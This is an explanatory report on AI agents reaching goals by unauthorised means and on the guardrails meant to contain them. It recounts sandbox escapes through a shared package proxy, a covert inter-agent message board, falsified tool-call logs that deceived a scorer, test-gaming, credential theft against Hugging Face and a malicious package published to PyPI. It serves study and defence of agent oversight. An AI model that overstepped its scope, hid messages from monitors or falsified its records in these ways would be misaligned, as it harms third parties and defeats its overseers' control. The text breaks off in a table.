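# How autonomous AI agents reach goals by unintended means, and how external guardrails constrain them

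## What an agent may do, what it was asked to do, and who enforces the difference

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, repeatedly chooses actions and acts on their results. It might run a command on a computer, change a database, send an email or make a payment. People use agents to write and repair software, sort inboxes, fill in web forms and run servers, and they usually state a goal and leave the steps to the agent. Sometimes the agent reaches the goal in a way nobody intended, such as by using a password that someone left in a file or cancelling a job that belongs to another team. *Unintended means* are ways of reaching the assigned goal that the agent's user or operator did not authorise, whether or not the software allowed them.

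Companies try to prevent this partly by training and instructing the model to stay within its assignment. They also build *external guardrails*, which are checks or limits outside the model that can stop an action regardless of what the model outputs. The two approaches differ because of how an agent runs.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types a request, for example to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, combines that request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into a text called the prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns text that is either a final answer to the user or a *tool call*, a request to run a named function, command or web request with given arguments. The harness runs the tool call,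 appends the output to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

The model emits text, and the harness carries out any action on a file or server, so other software can always refuse a request before it is executed. All the model's information about the current task also arrives as text in one long sequence, including the user's goal, the operator's rules, the contents of web pages and error messages. Codex labels each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight the model should give it, but the label doesn't disable any tool.

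Codex also illustrates the difference between describing a limit and enforcing one. Near the start of the prompt, it inserts a message about its *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's code can reach. The message lists the folders open for writing and explains the rules on network access. The sandbox itself enforces the limits, but only for the shell tool that Codex supplies to run commands. Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers are outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own guardrails. An agent can therefore have a tightly confined shell and an unconfined email tool.

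A constraint can therefore be placed in several parts of an agent system. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. One of its examples is an agent that files receipts from a business trip and must never submit expenses without the user's confirmation. Developers could train the model on ambiguous situations and reinforce the choice to pause, which Anthropic reports doing. The operator could write the rule into the prompt. A programmer could make the harness hold every submission until the user clicks a button. Or the company could change the environment by giving the agent an account that can draft claims but not submit them. Training and prompting affect how likely the model is to request a premature submission, while the button and the restricted account stop the submission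 even if the model requests it.

The meaning of "harness" varies, which can hide this difference. Anthropic uses the word for both instructions and guardrails. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and produces effects, and separates it from the environment, the world in which the task takes place. Under either definition, the harness includes both instructions that the model reads and checks that it cannot skip, though only the checks can stop a call.

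### Permission and scope

Suppose an engineer with access to her company's live systems restarts another team's service without being asked. Her account has the right to issue the command, so nothing blocks it, but her company will still treat the restart as an incident, usually called an unauthorised change. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) uses this example to separate technical permission, meaning that the platform will not stop the action, from delegation, meaning that somebody assigned the work. Access control enforces technical permission, while human organisations mostly rely on process, review and convention to enforce delegation.

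The same distinction applies to agents. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the harness permits, and let $D$ be the part of $P$ that the agent's instructions assign to it. Kanchi defines a violation as an action that changes the state of something and lies in $P$ but not in $D$:

$$V = \{\, a \in P \setminus D : a \text{ changes state} \,\}, \qquad D \subseteq P.$$

In the rest of this report, *permission* means $P$ and *scope* means $D$. Kanchi's detector reads a log and checks whether the platform permitted the action, whether the written assignment gave the resource to someone else, and whether the resource changed, so applying the definition doesn't require guessing about motives.

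$P$ is nearly always larger than $D$ because organisations grant permissions by role and revise them slowly, while assignments come task by task and can change within the hour. For example, an automated account that tests and releases software may be able to cancel any job in a project, even though its current ticket concerns only one. The gap can also widen during the work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authority drift" for cases where authority passes through several steps and the effective permission at the final tool is broader or longer-lived than what the user originally granted.

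Kanchi goes further and argues that no organisation can tailor permissions to each task at scale, so the gap is not a misconfiguration. This seems too strong as a claim about enforcement, because one of the defences in Kanchi's own experiments checks each action against the written assignment without changing the underlying permissions. Software can therefore enforce $D$ wherever somebody has written it down precisely.

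Often nobody has specified exactly what an agent may do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional software either allows or forbids each action for a given role, whereas an agent learns its scope mainly through ordinary language, which is ambiguous and depends on context. To test agents, they write each case as a contract that contains the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the authorisation. They then judge completion and authorisation separately. In one case, the user asks for a diagnosis of a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts the user's code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task but exceeded its scope, because nobody authorised a post from the user's account.

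This test does not depend on whether the agent causes harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks which of her emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already deleted some promotional messages. She has lost nothing of value, but the decision was hers, and being able to delete the messages did not give the agent the authority to do so.

Kanchi's formula covers that case because the mailbox changed, but it doesn't cover an agent that only reads data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of people supervising an agent through a scripted day, separates action overreach from data overreach. An agent commits action overreach if it telephones an airport when the task called for no phone call, and data overreach if it reads the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Reading the bank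 activity changes nothing, so a practical definition of scope also has to include what an agent may look at.

Some agents also act outside $P$ by getting past a technical barrier. Kanchi excludes these cases from the experiments but cites one as motivation, the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's test agents left their sandbox and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A smaller incident involved both kinds of act. In August 2026, Axios's *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reported that an Australian man had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked classes months beyond the system's normal limit, an act outside $P$ because it bypassed that limit. When the man asked to move up a waiting list, the assistant found that the system had no safeguard against one customer cancelling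 another's reservation, and it removed a stranger. By Kanchi's test, the platform permitted this cancellation, which puts it in $P$ but not in $D$.

To fix the cancellation problem, the operator of the booking system needs to add a check that nobody had thought to write. To fix the early bookings, the operator needs to find and repair the hole in its existing limit.

### Prompt injection and accidents

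News reports often group unintended means with other kinds of failure, including *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in data that the agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction. Anthropic's example is an email that tells the agent to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. An agent that complies is serving the attacker's goal, whereas an agent that uses unintended means is still working towards its user's. *Sapien* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, describes a case with no attacker, in which a web-browsing agent got a "not found" result during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

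In an *accident*, the agent takes an ordinary step of its assigned task and hits a hazard it did not see. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of another company, SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analyses this well-known case as an accident. The researchers built an offline copy in which a user reports a broken search function. The tests and the live site share one database, which is documented in a project file, and the test routine recreates a table there. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair, as a conscientious programmer would, wipes 1,206 live records. Current models did so in about half the sessions. When the researchers changed only the database the tests used, replacing it with a temporary one, the live records survived in all 15 sessions. This is good evidence that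 the shared database caused the loss in the rebuilt version.

In the original incident, the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, so the deletion also broke a rule. Real cases are often mixed like this, and labelling them takes judgement. When Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the causes of 72 incidents with real-world harm without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause in 55, so nearly a quarter could be classified differently.

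The categories are still worth keeping because they call for different defences. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection, whereas prompt injection made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. A filter that searches for planted instructions cannot prevent incidents in which nobody planted any. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in the company's coding agent, sorts dangerous actions into similar categories. Its term for unintended means is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic says this is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like sensible problem-solving carried too far. In an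 honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The other two categories are prompt injection and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not then see in practice.

### Symbolic and neural guardrails

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) classifies guardrails by how they reach a decision. A *symbolic guardrail* applies explicit rules in code, so the same call in the same state always gets the same answer. For example, before an airline's customer-service agent runs the cancellation function, a few lines of code can confirm that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. The paper also counts forced confirmation as symbolic if code, rather than the model, determines when to ask the user.

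A *neural guardrail* uses a second trained model to decide whether an action is allowed. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project. For riskier calls, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then allows or blocks the action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the mode as the standard setting on several subscription plans.

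A second model can judge questions that no programmer listed in advance, such as whether "clean up the old branches" covers branches on a shared server, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Hong and colleagues group training with neural guardrails because both make a bad action less likely but neither can rule it out. Symbolic guardrails can rule an action out, but only if someone can state the rule exactly. Even an airline's instruction not to offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it" requires a judgment about what counts as asking.

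In a hybrid approach, a language model writes the rules and ordinary code applies them. Hong and colleagues class it as neural because the rules inherit the model's errors. That is fair, although once a person has reviewed and frozen the rules, the code gives consistent verdicts, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the rules are right.

### Older versions of the problem

Both the behaviour and the main ideas for containing it predate language-model agents. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It steered in circles, hit the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means that a system satisfies the letter of its objective without producing the outcome its designers wanted. The gym assistant differs because it delivered what its user asked for, and the fault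 was in how it did so. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for shared computers. *Least privilege* means that each program and each user should have only the access that the job needs. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check every access to every object. A later commentary, *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, calls complete mediation the core of access control today. The 1975 paper's opening example was also an airline, with a human reservation agent who could make and cancel bookings for people whose names he could supply but might have no authority to print the passenger list.

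They called a use of information unauthorised when it went against the wishes of the person who controlled the information, and possibly against the constraints the system was supposed to enforce. That definition covers both actions in $P$ but outside $D$ and actions outside $P$. Engineers implement complete mediation with a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every action against a policy and allows or refuses it. In an agent, the natural place for one is between the model's request and the harness's execution of it, and it has to cover every tool. The Codex sandbox alone would not qualify, since it covers only the shell. Hong and colleagues found a plainer lapse in test environments for evaluating agents. In one of them, an airline agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken, because the rule against it appears in the prompt but the cancellation tool doesn't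 check it.

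## How OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face's servers

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to break in; OpenAI had given each one a self-contained exercise and tried to cut them all off from the internet and one another.

The public record is unusually detailed. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a log of events. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents had written and done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

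The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They could not run the main model themselves, and their remit covered only June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. It limited verbatim excerpts of reasoning to thirty and removed some details, including how it had trained the model and how large the agents' budgets were. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they flag it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions.

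The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors, so their counts are best read as estimates.

### The test and its sandbox

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. In each one, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Under the written instructions, the agent could use only the named flaw, and any other route would count as a failure.

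OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous hacking work and left out the system prompts and reviewing model that it uses with customers. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

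Many of the tasks unintentionally had no solution, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the flaw named in the task. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

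With the other safeguards off, containment depended on the sandbox. Each agent worked in an isolated container with no direct internet connection. Agents still needed to install software packages, which computers normally download from public registries, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository made by JFrog. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and passed them on to the agents. For agents on ExploitGym, it was the only connection out of the sandbox.

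Artifactory had its own internet connection, so a flaw that let an agent choose what Artifactory fetched would give the agent internet access. Agents in different containers also shared one copy of Artifactory, so an agent could find whatever another had stored there.

### The first message board

The trouble began during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent was working on a spreadsheet exercise that required Google Drive files it could not reach. After a long search for an alternative, it tried to make Artifactory fetch material from outside. The attempt failed but left a file in the repository. On May 12, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, deliberately left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the repository as an improvised message board.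 OpenAI also logs a stray file from April 20, but the May 12 note is the first known message.

The agents could write these notes without exploiting anything, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them store files. Writing the notes was still outside their scope. OpenAI relied on separate containers to keep the agents apart, which failed because all the containers had access to the same writable store.

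On May 26, agents got past the barrier to the internet, partly by using information from the board. They reached outside sites through Artifactory by exploiting a server-side request flaw, a type of bug that makes a server send web requests on someone else's behalf. On the same day, agents in an unrelated run, which did have a controlled web connection, used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July break-in.

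Training may have strengthened this behaviour. In one training exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full administrative control of its machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This evidence comes only from OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues did not study the model's training.

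According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May. The leaders who handled the next stage of the incident did not know about the board or understand its significance.

### An outage and an incomplete repair

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access credentials and obtained administrator rights over the repository. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

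The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, and they took the repository offline. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the path the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. The rebuilt repository started empty, so the message board was gone. The timeline in OpenAI's summary lists the rebuild under July 8, but the detailed log shows the new copy online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, the date Wijk and colleagues also give. Hacking evaluations resumed on July 7.

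The repair addressed the flaws OpenAI knew about but didn't change the setup. Artifactory still had its own internet connection, agents from separate containers still shared it, and they could still create folders in it without logging in. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on July 6, but another succeeded at 00:06 on July 8, less than two days after the rebuild. OpenAI didn't remove Artifactory from this research environment until July 20, after the damage had been done.

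### The second message board

Agents also rebuilt the message board, using folder names as messages. OpenAI dates the first such message to 16:01 on July 8, whereas Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00. The two times are probably compatible. The agent that started the main board had been creating test folders for about seven hours before it used one to ask for help, so OpenAI's log may show its first test. A smaller board was running elsewhere in the repository by 17:00.

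That agent's task was impossible because the program it was supposed to break discarded the faulty code's output, so exploiting the flaw could never reveal the flag. Three hours after the agent's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues.

Within hours, the agents had worked out from public material how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether an agent had used the named flaw. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which says that the scorer does check this. For the next few days, most of the activity on the board went into finding ways to fool the check described in the paper.

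This work became quite organised. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the board's founder and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents adopted words for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job, and later used cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Some ran experiments likely to end their own run, because the results would help others. Agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and confidently predicted system resets that never came.

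Agents also learned to falsify the record of their tool calls, so that the log showed one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied. These cases were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI relied on the container to keep agents away from the software that ran their commands, but agents that broke out into the surrounding virtual machine could interfere with that software. A guardrail that judges an agent by its logged tool calls is vulnerable to the same falsification if the agent can reach whatever produces the log.

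### From the sandbox to the internet

On July 9, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that surrounded its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. The second agent tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory, a service that was allowed to connect.

Agents had been reaching outside sites through Artifactory since the previous day, so some accounts date the escape to July 8 and others to July 9. The flaws differed from the ones OpenAI had just repaired. In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described a zero-day vulnerability, one that the software's maker did not yet know about.

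Artifactory was an awkward way to use the internet, and agents soon found a better one. On July 9, they took over a security-testing application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. The application was outside OpenAI's control and required no login, and agents found a way to run their own commands in it. They used it as a relay for web requests and later as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

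### Into Hugging Face

Agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks, such as records of earlier attempts. Some of it was in datasets that required the owner's approval to access, so the board's founder asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted what it had found to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials with permission to write to the platform, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. Hugging Face's login gave no protection because the account holders' keys were already public. The agents now had the permissions of those accounts, though none of the owners had authorized them.

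Early on July 11, the same agent found a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets. The flaw exposed files from the server, including credentials for Hugging Face's internal systems. Those credentials were on the message board within half an hour. At 16:07 that day, another agent used a different kind of flaw to run commands on one of the servers.

Agents eventually ran code on 41 production servers of this type. In under 13 hours, they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's internal network and messaging system. One agent modified a private code repository and proposed the change for review, but nobody merged it.

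The agents used previously unknown flaws to get into the servers that open strangers' files, then used credentials stored there to go further. Those servers should have been isolated from the rest of the company. A server that previews datasets will sometimes have a bug, and least privilege is meant to limit the harm by restricting what else that server can reach.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions, but this figure is second-hand, and OpenAI's report gives no total.

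At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Meanwhile, agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems again, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a research cluster.

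An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's cloud accounts arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19, just over eight days after the first disclosure of data from Hugging Face's servers. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and this connected the two cases. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

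OpenAI reported that it stopped all work with that family of research models by July 23, ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives on July 25, and found and shut down one remaining version on July 29.

Monitoring was meant to catch what the other barriers let through, and it produced warnings weeks before the shutdown. Staff let the run continue after the June 27 warning. After the July 5 warning, OpenAI opened a security incident and paused some evaluations, but it restarted the hacking tests two days later, after rebuilding Artifactory. Its existing system for reading agents' reasoning mostly covered employees' use of coding agents, not research runs like these. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened,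 and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to check the claim.

### What the agents' reasoning shows

The models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call the chain of thought. It is not a complete record of what causes a model's behaviour, but in it some agents explicitly noted that the attack was outside what they were authorized to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found many such remarks, but no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

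Agents that recognised the limit rarely changed what they did. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A third declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers but went on using the stolen credentials. A fourth vetoed a plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

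Messages from other agents strongly influenced what the agents did. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its assignment did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The exchange resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker was involved and the agents shared the same broad aim. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training carried over to the improvised board.

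The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote in its first notice on July 21 that the agents broke in to obtain test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could make an illegitimate answer look legitimate. They base this on an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, of which 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was labeled the primary motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

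Even so, Wijk and colleagues' account seems better supported, because it explains why agents kept going for days after they had the correct flags, which a search for answers does not. OpenAI moved closer to this account in its August summary. It still named looking up solutions as a primary driver, but acknowledged that many agents continued because of what they assumed about the scorer. Keeping the answers off Hugging Face would therefore not have removed the main reason for breaking in, whereas an accepted way to report that a task was impossible might have.

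### How far the case applies to ordinary use

The test conditions were very unusual. OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack, with the usual blocks turned off, and most ran on a model it never meant to release. Many had impossible tasks, and budgets far larger than those available in OpenAI's products. Agents that could do more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Tens of thousands of agents were running in parallel, which made it likely that some would find each other.

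After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how much the missing safeguards mattered. It found that using the harness and system prompt from its products could reduce the tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. It also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and it does not describe the experiments in enough detail for anyone to check the results. Still, they suggest that the July behaviour is a poor guide to what a customer's coding agent will do.

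The spreadsheet and protein tasks in May are closer to everyday work, and those agents had no instruction to hack anything. A missing file and a shared service within reach were enough to start the attempts on Artifactory and the first message board. But the agents were research models in training, and OpenAI found the episodes by searching retrospectively for problems. The July numbers have a similar limit. Wijk and colleagues studied agents that had found the board, so 700 out of 1,200 is the share that joined the attack after contact with the others. It cannot be used to estimate how often an agent working alone would do the same.

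## Other cases of agents using access, data or credentials they were not meant to use

After the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies reviewed their own test records, and outside researchers began looking for traces of agents on the public web. Most of the cases they found predate the attack, and some had gone unnoticed for months. Few involved anything as difficult as finding the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in Artifactory. More often, somebody had left an internet connection open or put a working password where anyone could find it.

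### Security tests with a live internet connection

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. All three happened in exercises supplied by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models. In each exercise, the model had to break into another machine and retrieve a secret string. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the string. Anthropic ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses in its public products,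 to measure what the models could do.

In the exercise for Claude Opus 4.7, the invented target company shared its name with a real company's website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It did this in four runs, collecting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

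Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the fictional company's files telling new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways of finding money for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security firm that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the firm's infrastructure.

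Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date as proof that the whole setting was staged.

An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target either. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being prompted.

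Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on July 27, then published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had arguably acted reasonably given what they had been told. On September 9, it largely withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. Stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool outputs without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was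 real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, which the company calls biased reasoning, and that the model had been reckless about the consequences.

The reruns also weaken the most hopeful finding in the July account, that one model stopped by itself. When restarted from other points in the same transcript, that model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better, going ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. This suggests that a clear statement of scope, which Anthropic had not provided, would have helped in its case.

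The September account also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. In the incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise, found that it couldn't, and went on to break into third parties' systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the session ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process. After finding the transcripts, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

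Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, which Anthropic still calls concerning. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on a real network.

In July Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Its tests showed that the hacking classifiers from one released model would have stopped all three original incidents, and that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion, that nothing real was at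 stake.

Meta disclosed a similar incident in August after a third party discovered it. Testers had accidentally given its model Muse Spark 1.1 a live internet connection and the name of a real company instead of a fictional one, according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*. The model found a vulnerability at the company, accessed information and made changes.

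The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models, deliberately connected models to the internet in a test comparing a new practice network with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two networks, for 122 runs in total. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs, between July 25 and 28. Noqta, a technology site, attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included an attempt at a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install. The agent had created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub to approach a real project.

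The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. By then the activity had gone on for days. AISI published its account on August 4.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that Mythos 5 was running without its hacking safeguards, as in Anthropic's own tests. AISI described the sustained attempt to deceive people as novel behaviour. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, found it unsurprising because the models had learned from reports by professional hackers who routinely use such deception. AISI had planned for the models to be online, but not for whom they might contact.

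### Ordinary research that turned into probing

Unlike the models in those tests, the OpenAI model that reached Australia's Medicare statistics had not been asked to attack anything. On June 18, 2026, the model, which was in training, was researching public medical information when it gained access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that it reached non-public as well as public files. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on September 10, twelve weeks later.

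Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public that month, saying that OpenAI's agents had hacked into the country's universal health insurance system. That claim goes further than the facts his government has given. Officials said that the portal holds statistics about Medicare and medicines but no individual's medical information, and that the underlying Medicare systems were not compromised. The agent still read files that the government had not meant to publish.

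Researchers found other cases on urlquery.net, a free service for checking suspicious links. The service opens a web address in its own browser and reports what it finds, so an agent whose own connection is restricted can use it to fetch pages. On September 23, Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies AI behaviour, published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added cases from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can also fetch pages on request.

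The two reports describe five sites where agents looking for ordinary data tried hacking techniques:

| Site | Dates in 2026 | Data sought | Step taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | May 25–26 | A photograph | Seven probes for security flaws | No sign of success |
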